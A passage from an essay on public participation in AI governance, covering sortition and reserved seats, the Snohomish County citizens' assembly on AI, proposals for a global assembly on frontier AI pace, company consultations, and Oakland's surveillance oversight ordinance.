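City councillors have the best formal credentials, since voters can choose and remove them. But 4% of residents will seldom decide an election, and a voter who is furious about the agent may still prefer her councillor's views on housing and schools. Carers who commute from outside the city cannot vote there.

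A disability charity probably knows far more about missed visits than the councillors do, and it will still be around after the next election. But its clients may never have chosen it to speak for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites research showing that representatives who resemble a group can still betray its worst-off members. Saward, in *What's going on in representation*, suggests asking what the people described in a claim think of it and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims.

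Unlike the charity, the carers' union can bargain with the employer. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces much of today's participatory research to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers helped unions negotiate over new technology at work. But a union represents workers, so a client who wants to get up at seven needs a different representative from a carer who wants to start at eight. Carers outside the union may have no representative at all.

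Companies often prefer to consult users. Birhane and colleagues describe how large American companies adopted participatory design in the same period to make better office products at lower cost, and the people who helped did not need to gain anything. In home care, the user is an office manager who tells the agent what to do. She can explain why the screen is confusing, but the person receiving care is the one who could be left stuck in bed.

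Meg Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, recommends starting with the people most likely to be harmed. She argues that their advice leads to specific changes that also protect everyone else, without claiming that they represent everyone. Home-care clients would know, for example, that a visit an hour late matters much more in the morning than in the afternoon. But the clients who depend most on visits may find it hardest to get to a meeting, and the others have not authorized those who do come to speak for them. Those who come may also give little thought to the taxpayers who fund the service. Young acknowledges that this approach is hard to use with commercial AI systems, which affect innumerable communities at once.

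### A lottery for 40 seats

The city could avoid choosing among these groups by drawing names at random (sortition). Nobody can pack the panel with supporters, and it will include people who would never have volunteered. Brown (2006) argues in *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation* that selection by lottery gives members a "lay authority" to contribute from their own experience. It does not authorise them to act for others, because nobody has consented to being represented by them. The next section covers how such panels have worked with AI.

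If 4% of residents receive home care, a plain lottery for 40 seats will select 1.6 of them on average. The chance that it selects none is 0.96 to the power 40, or about 20%, and the chance that it selects exactly one is about 33%. More than half the time, the panel will have at most one member who knows what it is like to depend on the service.

Organisers usually try to improve on this by matching the panel's mix of ages and sexes to the population's. This makes no difference to home-care clients' chances if they are spread evenly across ages and sexes, but it helps a little if they are all old. In that case, the oldest fifth of residents would be guaranteed eight seats, and one in five people in that age group would be a client, so the chance of a panel with no clients falls to 0.8 to the power 8, or about 17%.

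| How the city fills the 40 seats | Clients on the panel | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | 1.6 on average | 19.5% |
| Balanced by age, if all clients are in the oldest fifth | 1.6 on average | 16.8% |
| Balanced by age and sex, if all clients are women in the oldest fifth, who make up a tenth of residents | 1.6 on average | 13.0% |
| Balanced by whether people receive home care | 1 or 2 | 0% |
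| Ten seats reserved for clients | At least 10 | 0% |

Balancing by age and sex is still worthwhile because it prevents a panel made up mostly of retired men. But it protects a small group only as far as age and sex predict who belongs to that group. The city could instead balance the panel by whether people use home care. That would guarantee clients a seat or two, but they would still have only about 4% of the votes.

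A larger panel has the same limitation. Brown notes that deliberative polls, which survey people before and after a discussion, use plain random samples but involve several hundred participants. A panel of 300 would have 12 clients on average and almost always at least one, but the other members could still outvote them. This supports Meg Young's worry that random samples dilute the concerns of the people with most at stake.

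The case for reserved seats is that a small group may need more than its numerical share to get a proper hearing. Iris Marion Young argued that where injustice has pushed some groups out of politics, fairness generally requires special measures to bring them into decision-making bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites Anne Phillips, who says that members of excluded groups can raise interests that others have overlooked, and Jane Mansbridge, who thinks their presence matters most where there is mistrust or where people have not yet worked out what their interests are. Both conditions are likely with a new agent, since few clients will have a settled opinion about scheduling software before it fails them. Ten clients on the panel can also show where clients disagree, which is difficult for a lone client who is expected to speak for the rest.

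A common objection to reserved seats is that they treat a varied group as if it had one set of interests. Young answers that the seats represent a perspective, and people who share a perspective can want different things. Giving a quarter of the votes to 4% of the residents is harder to justify. The city could reduce this problem by letting the clients participate fully in the discussion but giving them extra votes only on matters such as how late a visit may be.

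The city should also fill the reserved seats by lottery from its list of home care clients, so that neither officials nor a charity can choose the most agreeable ones. This method wouldn't work for an airline's agent, because nobody has a list of the people whose bookings it will cancel next year.

### Indigenous authority and community councils

Some decisions about AI concern things that belong to a whole people, such as traditional knowledge or recordings of a language. Individual consent works poorly for these, because one member can give away what belongs to everyone. The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance address this problem. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over how others use it. Those who work with the data are responsible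 for showing that it supports the people it came from, and Indigenous people's rights and wellbeing should be the main concern throughout.

Indigenous authorities have a good claim to speak for their people in such cases, because their standing does not depend on the developer who wants the data. But outsiders have abused such arrangements before. Birhane and colleagues describe how in the 1920s the British Empire governed parts of Africa through local chiefs, whose traditional authority made colonial rule look like participation. A developer could similarly deal with whichever leader is most willing to sign. Members who live elsewhere or disagree with their leaders may also have little influence.

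Two early projects try to give communities lasting control over AI systems. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, describes them from the point of view of a researcher who works on both. In Malawi, a team from New York University and local partners are building a system for reporting crises by voice. Community councils are meant to oversee its use of data, its updates and where it is deployed. In the Philippines, the researchers are working with Kalinga State University on an Indigenous Knowledge Data Collaborative, through which communities would control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge.

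In both projects, the community keeps the authority itself, unlike in a data trust, where trustees make decisions on its behalf. Both projects are also meant to continue after launch. The OECD article cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, most of which only consulted people about narrow details. Communities often help design a system and then lose their influence once it is running. This matters a great deal for agents because an update can change how an agent behaves long after a community has agreed to it.

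The article describes several difficulties. Travel, translation and payments to participants in Malawi cost more than a typical AI development budget allows for, and short-term grants may run out. Councils can be too slow for an emergency. Gender, age and ethnicity also affect whose views count within a community, and a council does not remove those differences. The projects are too new to show whether the councils can stop an update that the developers want.

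### Could a language model speak for people who are absent?

An organiser who cannot reach home-care clients or Kenyan growers could prompt a language model to answer as one of them. This would cost almost nothing, and the model would be available for every meeting. It would be useful only if its answers matched the group's views, including how much members disagree with one another. A model that gives the average client's answer forty times leaves out that disagreement, which is most of what the reserved seats were meant to provide.

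There are reasons to expect this failure. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang et al., 2026) argues that common training methods combine many people's preferences into a single score, which pushes models towards a middle position and erases minority views. Developers also often discard training examples on which people disagree. The paper cites earlier research which found that ChatGPT's mixed cultural profile matched no real population.

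Bao and colleagues also gave 91 difficult prompts to four current models. Some prompts involved groups with legitimate reasons to disagree, and others involved conflicting goals or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% if partial successes count. In some of the failures, the model gave a mainstream answer that merged the positions of different groups. This is indirect evidence about stand-ins, because the researchers did not ask the models to imitate particular people and compare the results with those people's answers. They wrote the prompts to expose failures, so the percentages do not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

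Even a model that predicted a group's answers perfectly would not be its representative in Pitkin's sense, because the group did not choose it and could not remove it. If nobody told the group's members about the model, they also could not dispute its predictions. Lagerspetz similarly argues that appointing a person to speak for future generations may lead to better decisions but is not participation, because people who do not yet exist cannot authorise anyone.

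A more modest use is to have a model suggest questions that a panel has overlooked, which the panel can then ask the people affected. This could work for people who can be reached, such as the growers in the supermarket example, but not for future generations.

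## What happens when ordinary people are asked to set rules for AI?

In May 2026, residents of Snohomish County in Washington State, chosen by lottery, began three weekends of meetings about how their local government should use AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes the county as the largest place in the United States to hold a citizens' assembly and the first to use one for AI policy. The members dealt mostly with software that the county buys, not with agents that enter a community uninvited, but their experience shows in some detail how laypeople write rules for AI that affects them.

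### From 15,000 letters to 29 voters

The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use the method, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper. Councilmembers Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, suggested AI as the subject after noticing press reports that officials in nearby cities were using ChatGPT to write speeches, draft policy and answer residents' emails. Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, organised the assembly.

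The lottery had two stages. Civic Genius first posted 15,000 letters to random addresses. According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, it also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. A computer program then drew 40 people from those who replied, so that the group matched the county on traits such as age, gender, race and location. People with strong feelings about AI were presumably more likely to reply, and balancing the group by age and race does little to correct for that.

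Of the 40 people selected for the assembly, only 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final vote. (Accounts that give the assembly 40 members use the number selected.) Dropouts like these hurt small groups most. For the home-care clients in the previous section, shrinking the panel from 40 to 29 would raise the chance that none of them would be on it from about 20% to about 31%.

Members received $500 for about 40 hours of work, or about $12.50 an hour, less than Washington's minimum wage. The organisers also provided childcare. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator who used to collect public comments for a nearby city, said ordinary consultations attract too many older, retired homeowners and too few young working families (KNKX, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, 2026). Five foundations paid for the project, which kept the county from controlling the assembly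 through its budget but means a second assembly would need new donors.

### What the members heard

For most of the first weekend, technology and law professors, people from AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway gave talks and took questions. The members also saw a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence plate cameras, Microsoft's Copilot and a program called Cora, which helps emergency operators decide what to ask a caller. One member wondered why they were there if the county had already made its choices. Others worried that Cora might one day replace the operators.

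A common objection to assemblies is that laypeople don't know enough. Some of the members did not know what a large language model was when they arrived, though others worked with AI professionally. Al Hleileh, who runs Civic Marketplace, a company in government purchasing, told Barrett and Greene that the members asked him more searching questions than officials usually do. They wanted to know who is accountable when an algorithm influences a permit decision, and what happens to their data if somebody buys the company that holds it. His praise is somewhat weaker evidence because his company supported the article and helped produce it.

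Mead's stronger point was that the members probably knew more about AI than the councilmembers who would vote on their proposals. He also told Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, that most elected officials, including himself, have little idea how government uses AI. If so, laypeople set the rules either way, but only the members have spent 40 hours on the subject.

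Lack of expertise becomes a problem when a rule has to include a number. One group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit found wrong more than 15% of the time, and others wanted the limit closer to 5%. Neither figure means much until somebody defines what counts as an error and how much harm it does. An error rate of 5% might be tolerable in software that transcribes training sessions but disastrous in software that sorts emergency calls.

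No county employee addressed the assembly, even though county staff were best placed to explain such differences. The county's communications director told KNKX that the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department. Keeping staff away was probably a mistake. Members could have questioned them without giving them any control over the recommendations, much as a jury hears from witnesses. Members knew which tools the county had but could not ask the people who ran them how often the tools failed.

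### Who chose the question?

The organisers gave the assembly a fixed question, known as its remit. An announcement from the same organisation, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, describes the task as considering how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient. That wording assumes the county should use AI. Hillary Moralez, a member who calls herself a bit of a Luddite, told KNKX that she had hoped to stop everything but had come to understand that this was not an option. Bogiatzis-Gibbons complains that most accountability schemes likewise skip the decision about whether to use AI at all.

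Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres and said that the facilitators kept steering people back to the subject. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, answered that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls directly. A remit is useful because a council can do little with opinions about AI in general, but the county does control some of what Rhodes wanted to discuss. Less than three weeks after the assembly's last meeting, the council approved an emergency pause of at least six months on data centres (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The council's *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* applies the pause to the parts of the county outside any city. There is no sign that the assembly played any part in the decision.

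Rhodes and a few others wrote their own list of environmental proposals outside the sessions, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to add it to the final report as an appendix. A simple improvement would be to let members vote to widen the question on the first weekend.

The choice of exercises can also steer a group. On the second weekend, members acted out scenes, including one in which someone having a heart attack calls an automated emergency line that fails to detect how serious it is. This gets people thinking about what a failure of AI would feel like, but a scene in which software instantly translates for a caller who speaks no English would have pushed them toward its benefits. Members spent most of the weekend writing down their ideas, discussing them in pairs and small groups, and sticking comments on one another's drafts. Moralez left thinking that AI could help with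 translation, while Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had wanted the county to make the most of AI, said he had begun to think more about its social effects.

### What survives an 80% vote

On the last day, members voted anonymously by phone. A proposal needed 80% support to become a full recommendation, and 35 of more than 50 passed. Proposals with between 50% and 80% support also went into the report, with a lower label.

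With 29 voters, a proposal needed 24 votes to reach the 80% threshold. One proposal was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace an entire department or type of job. It got 79%, which is 23 votes if everybody voted, so it failed by one vote. A high threshold makes it hard for the council to dismiss the results as the work of a faction, but it also lets six people block something the other 23 want.

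A high threshold favours uncontroversial proposals. More than 95% of members agreed that the county should consider the budget implications of AI, which it would presumably do anyway. The one unanimous recommendation was to use AI only where it is the best solution, after weighing the scale of the problem and the tool's efficiency, accuracy and accountability. This at least requires someone to justify each system before the county buys it, but the council could accept the principle without changing what it buys.

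Other recommendations were more specific. If an algorithm's output harms a resident, a county employee should check the result by hand and offer a way to appeal. The airline passenger's brother would have needed this kind of review and appeal when the agent cancelled his seat. The county should tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system, and its staff should disclose when they use AI to answer emails. Humans should make the final decisions. Residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks. The county should also audit its systems, with riskier ones on a different schedule.

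The members also wanted a permanent "human oversight board" of technical experts, residents and county employees. Mhindra Lukka, one of the members, said the board should classify each system by risk and work out how to audit it. County employees on the board might be judging systems that their own managers had bought, and a board that could only audit would have to ask the council to switch a system off.

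### What the county has done since

Assembly members presented their report to the council on 8 July. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported that the council responded by recognizing their work. HeraldNet had earlier reported that the council would also hold public hearings and then say which proposals it did or did not plan to implement, and why. Press coverage since July has not mentioned any such reply, or any recommendation becoming law. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announced a November event where Mead and Nehring were due to speak, lists what the assembly approved but nothing that the council had adopted.

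Mead had said beforehand that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, and that he would be disappointed if it set the recommendations aside. A few months is not long for local legislation. But the council faces no penalty for doing nothing, apart from some embarrassment. In Bovens's terms, the council accepted a duty to explain itself to a forum, the assembly, which no longer meets.

Governments have often implemented recommendations from citizens' assemblies. The most widely cited figures come from the 2020 report *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Among the 55 assemblies and similar bodies with follow-up data, authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of cases, all of them in 36% and none in 11%.

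These figures probably overstate how often governments act on recommendations. The OECD knew what had happened in fewer than one in five of the nearly 300 cases it had collected, and officials who act on recommendations have more reason to keep track of them. Counting recommendations also gives an instruction to consider the budget the same weight as the creation of an oversight board. A government may carry out much less than it accepts in principle. President Macron promised to pass on nearly all of the 149 proposals from France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. The convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

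Assemblies have had the most influence where they were attached to a process with legal force. In Ireland, the government put an assembly's proposal on abortion to a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters approved it in 2018. Paris has a permanent assembly with a collaborative drafting process meant to carry recommendations through to implementation, which Claudia Chwalisz describes in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In the United States, Lukensmeyer (2026) finds that such experiments have multiplied rapidly in states and cities, while Congress deals with the public much as it did before.

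Slow deliberation is a more serious problem for AI than for abortion law. Snohomish took a year to go from the council's vote to the final report, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues that slowing things down a little may be desirable, because it gives people time to reach legitimate decisions that take safety into account. That time helps only if the technology is held back until they decide, which is not the case in a county that already uses the tools.

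*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, offers a better answer. An assembly could agree in advance on limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. Neither job requires 40 people to meet during the emergency. This approach also favours the general wording that an 80% threshold encourages. A rule that residents must know when they are dealing with an AI system will still make sense when the system is an agent that can issue permits, but a list of approved products would be out of date within months.

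### A global assembly on the pace of AI

A county can decide which software it buys, but it has no say in how quickly AI companies build more powerful models. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose that a citizens' assembly decide that pace. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They want the assembly to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

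Their starting point is that the heads of the leading companies say they want to slow down but cannot. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. But each company fears its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. The two races are connected because the main argument American companies and officials use against binding rules is that China will win.

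Landemore and Tang think this situation is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so they go after hares only if they doubt one another.

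To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that slowing down is worth 10 to a company if its rival also slows down and nothing if the rival doesn't, while racing is worth 6 either way.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 6 | 6 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 10p on average, so the company should slow down if p is above 0.6. Trust is enough to solve the problem, but it takes a lot of trust when there are many players. If each of six rivals is 90% likely to keep to the agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, which is below the 60% needed. Each rival would have to be about 92% reliable.

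Now suppose that racing against a rival who has slowed down is worth 12 instead of 6, because the winner gets the whole market or a decisive military advantage. Racing is then the better choice in both columns, and no amount of trust changes that. The argument therefore depends on whether companies and governments really prefer a shared slowdown to a lead. Landemore and Tang say they should, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A company that thinks it can handle the risks better than its rivals may not agree. The public statements of September are some evidence for the stag hunt, but a company that planned to race would also have good reason to make them.

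If AI competition is a stag hunt, the players need assurance more than coercion. Landemore and Tang divide assurance into verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which could supply the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators, who judge them against risk thresholds the companies define. This gives rivals, especially rival governments, little reason to be reassured.

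An assembly would be harder for any one company or country to control. Its members, chosen by lottery, could not inspect a training run, so they would presumably rely on the evaluators for measurements and decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. This would stop companies from writing their own thresholds but do less to resolve doubts about the measurements, so the assembly would need a say in who the evaluators are and who pays them.

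The stag-hunt argument implies that the players would keep to a pace because they could see others keeping to it. Landemore's essay from the previous month, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, is more specific and proposes a global constitution for AI in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology. People from around the world would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, ideally convened by the United Nations and accompanied by referendums.

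The resulting document would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, through reputation and over decades. Landemore adds that those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. These are real penalties, but they would have to be imposed by companies and governments, the same parties that cannot trust one another to slow down. A norm that takes decades to gain force also seems too slow for a race that she fears may be over in a few years.

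The first stage also leaves out people who don't use chatbots. Landemore accepts that this would limit the result's legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That correction took a very long time, and women had to fight for it. People whom agents affect without their knowledge, such as the Kenyan growers in the supermarket example, would at least need a guaranteed place in the later stages. Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found the values reflected in AI models' answers are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries surveyed, so the models that summarise people's answers could distort them.

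In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore and Tang, with Andrew Sorota, made an earlier case for choosing people by lottery to govern AI. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that was then being set up, though its first subject was climate change.

### Assemblies that communities run themselves

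Another plan, the Citizens' Track, starts locally. It is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Its website, Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, lists supporters including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper and sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

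Local assemblies could notice things that a global one would miss. For example, people in a town where a hospital uses an agent to book appointments know which patients don't have a smartphone. Starting locally also avoids part of the sponsor problem, since a community with its own toolkit can choose its own question.

But using a toolkit does not oblige anyone else to listen. Snohomish's council had at least promised in advance to receive the recommendations. A tenants' group may have no such promise from its landlord, who can then ignore even an excellent assembly about the landlord's screening software. Such groups would do well to get a written commitment to reply before sending invitations, while the landlord or hospital still wants their cooperation. They would also need money. Snohomish's stipends alone would have come to $20,000 if all 40 people had stayed, not counting eight facilitators,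 postage or childcare.

### When AI companies ask the public

AI companies can change their products without waiting for a council or a treaty, so they could in theory act on a public consultation within weeks. Anthropic consulted the public in 2023 through a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The company trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles that a model learns to judge its own answers against. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative constitution. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. Anthropic counted 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

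Researchers then turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared that model with one trained on the company's own constitution. Landemore reports that the model trained on the public constitution produced less biased outputs in some areas, and takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model. This is encouraging, but a lower score on a test of bias doesn't show that the model did what the participants wanted. The researchers also had to merge and reword the statements to make them usable for training, which gave them a good deal of influence over the result.

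The effect on Anthropic's products was small. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and some outside experts, but without public input. Anthropic had meanwhile used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope for from it. The interviews took one week, included only users, and did not ask them to vote on rules.

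OpenAI made its first attempt in 2023, when it gave grants to 10 teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of an exercise it calls collective alignment. More than 1,000 people in various countries ranked several possible answers to difficult prompts and gave their reasons. OpenAI then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that they mostly matched. Where they differed, the company drafted possible changes, adopted some and explained why it rejected others. For example, it decided against allowing more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.

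This is the clearest case of a company changing a written rule after asking the public, and OpenAI published enough for outsiders to see what it had refused. The refusal may well have been right, since a thousand people ranking answers one at a time would struggle to see the effects of sending tailored propaganda to millions. But OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the disagreements and decided which ones counted. The participants also worked alone, so unlike Raithatha and Moralez in Snohomish, they never had to answer another person's objection.

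Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs deliberative polls, which survey participants before and after they read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups and question experts. In 2022, Meta used this approach with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. It held two smaller forums on generative AI in the next two years.

In 2025 the lab announced a forum on AI agents with companies including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. About 500 people in the United States and India took part. They were more comfortable with agents that do low-risk tasks than with agents in medicine or finance, and wanted safeguards such as human approval. Involving several companies makes it harder for any one of them to shape the questions to suit itself, though they could still shape the questions to suit interests they share. The participants also gave opinions rather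 than draft rules, so a company could respond to their wish for human approval by asking users to confirm every payment or by adding a setting that few users will find.

### Consultation is not the same as challenge

In a 2025 position paper, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed a scale called Democracy Levels for judging such efforts. It measures how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. At level 0, a company or government decides alone. At level 1, it consults the public and then makes the decision itself. At higher levels, up to level 5, the public process gains more authority over the decision and then over which decisions it takes up. The scale doesn't measure how well a process is run, so an excellent assembly can still have a low level.

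By this standard, all the completed exercises in this section are at about level 1. The Snohomish exercise was more thorough than OpenAI's survey, and the council had to reply to it, but the council kept all the decision-making power. In Collective Constitutional AI, the public's principles determined how an experimental model was trained, but Anthropic adopted only one of them for the product that people use. Landemore and Tang's assembly would be well above level 1 if companies agreed in advance to keep to the pace it set. If its conclusions were no more binding than the Universal Declaration, it would have a much larger audience than the other exercises but would still be at level 1.

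Level 1 has some value. OpenAI changed its rules, and a company that knows what people dislike may avoid some harm. The risk is that a company will use the exercise as cover, pointing to the thousand people it consulted when somebody objects to a decision those people never discussed. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in a 2020 paper on machine learning. A company's intentions are hard to prove, so it is more useful to ask what it would have done without the consultation. If nobody can name a decision that the consultation changed, the public has given the company some legitimacy and received nothing in return.

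The companies that have consulted the public have asked how a chatbot should answer a difficult question and whether an agent should ask before it spends money, but not whether to build the next model. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. A poll is a poor way to make such a decision because people answer in seconds and nobody tells them the downsides of a pause, which would be a good reason to put the question to an assembly.

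Even a perfect consultation is not enough, because the company decides when it begins, what it covers and when it ends. People who have been harmed need to be able to start the process themselves. If an AI agent cancels a passenger's seat, he wants to make the airline explain what happened and put it right, and he may also want to argue that the rule the agent followed is a bad one. For that he needs a right to complain even though he is not a customer of the AI company, a deadline for the reply, and someone other than the company to decide whether the reply is good enough.

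Companies can reasonably object that an open complaints process would attract rivals, trolls and perhaps other people's agents, who could file complaints faster than anyone could read them. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, handles a similar volume by choosing a small number of cases that raise wider issues. Meta has committed to following the board's rulings on individual posts and responding publicly to its policy recommendations. But Meta also set up the board, funds it through a trust and can reject those recommendations, so the board is a poor model of public control. Still, it can reverse a particular decision after someone outside the company complains, and none of the consultations on AI gave anyone that power.

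## What has resident oversight of policing and surveillance technology achieved?

San Diego installed more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and sensors, for stated purposes such as saving energy and managing traffic. It later emerged that police had used the footage to investigate crimes. Cities Today reports that in September 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras off until the city had a law to govern them. San Diego passed that law in 2022. Like similar ordinances elsewhere in the United States, it requires public approval before police acquire surveillance technology. Twenty-five places had passed such ordinances by 2021, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026).

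Unlike the consultations on AI, these reviews are compulsory.

### How Oakland approves a camera

Oakland, California, has one of the strongest surveillance oversight ordinances, and residents largely wrote it. Joe DeVries's *Surveillance Ordinance* (2017), a staff report to the council, traces it to a dispute over a surveillance centre at the city's port. In 2014 the council required a privacy policy before the centre could open, and it set up a committee to write one. That committee led to a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission, which drafted the ordinance with city staff. The council adopted it in 2018. The commission has nine volunteer seats: one for each of the seven districts, one for the at-large councilmember and one for the mayor.

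If the police want microphones that detect gunshots, Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires staff to notify the commission's chair before anyone applies for a grant or invites bids. The chair puts the plan on the next agenda. Staff then write a public impact report and a public use policy. The impact report must explain how the microphones work, where they may go, what they cost and how they could affect civil liberties. It must also list the alternatives and say why each is inadequate. The use policy, which courts can enforce, states who may use the recordings, for what purpose, how long the city keeps them and who else can have them.

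The commission discusses both documents at a public meeting and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can take the proposal to the council without one. The council then holds a public hearing. It may approve the microphones only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil rights and liberties, and that no cheaper or less harmful alternative would work as well. Oakland's commission can only advise the council, unlike a research ethics board, which can block a study.

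After the council approves a technology, staff must report each year how much data it collected, who received the data, what residents complained about, whether anyone broke the policy, and whether the technology worked. The council then weighs the costs and benefits again, and if it changes its mind, the city must stop using the technology.

Anyone can sue to make the city obey the ordinance, even if they weren't personally harmed. People the city has surveilled in violation of it can claim damages of at least $1,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greater, and the city pays the legal fees of those who win. The ordinance also bans secrecy agreements with vendors. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws*, found such a ban in only three of the 14 places she compared, although eight gave citizens at least a limited right to sue.

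City staff supported the ordinance but had reasonable worries. DeVries warned that a draft could expose an employee to damages for filing a report late, and that reviewing equipment the city had used for years would take an unknown amount of staff time. The draft also made reckless violations a crime, but the 2021 text instead provides for retraining, suspension or dismissal.

Police can skip the process in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, or at an event with more than 10,000 people, but they must report to the commission afterwards. In Oakland the police need only believe in good faith that there is an emergency. Detroit's 2021 ordinance has a similar exception. Pandey and Saxena report that the organiser Tawana Petty immediately objected to letting the police department decide for itself what counts as an emergency.

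The 2021 amendments strengthened Oakland's law in some ways and weakened it in another. They extended an existing ban on face recognition to other biometric surveillance and to software that predicts crime. But the amended law also allows equipment that predates the ordinance to stay in use until the council votes on it. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Adding Chapter 9.64 to the Oakland Municipal Code* (2018) had no such clause. As a result, a slow review delays the use of new equipment but lets older equipment stay in use.

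### What happened when the commission said no

In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, which sells cameras that record the number plate of every passing car. It cited the risk that other agencies would get the data (Davis Vanguard, *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*, 2025). A council committee also declined to support the contract in November, but the full council approved it 7–1 in December.

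Eight months later, nobody had signed the contract, so the public hearing had settled less than either side thought. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who had checked with the police regularly since March said he knew of no confirmed explanation for the delay. The cameras were running anyway, possibly under an older agreement with the state highway patrol. Some extras that the police had called essential, such as cameras that can turn and zoom, had never arrived.

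The annual report was more useful. It showed that police had collected about 638 million plate records in 2025, or roughly 1.7 million a day, from nearly 300 cameras. Residents would have had little chance of learning this without the ordinance. There is still disagreement about who can see the records. The reporter says police let dozens of agencies search them, including some outside California. A police representative told Oakland North (2025) that the department had blocked agencies from other states since it began using the cameras.

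In June 2026 the commission voted 5–0 to recommend the annual report on the plate readers, finding that their benefits outweighed their costs. The vote was not necessarily a reversal, because it concerned a year's use of the readers rather than a new contract. The membership had also changed, and only three of the five who voted appear on the commission's member list from September 2025, when two of the nine seats were vacant.

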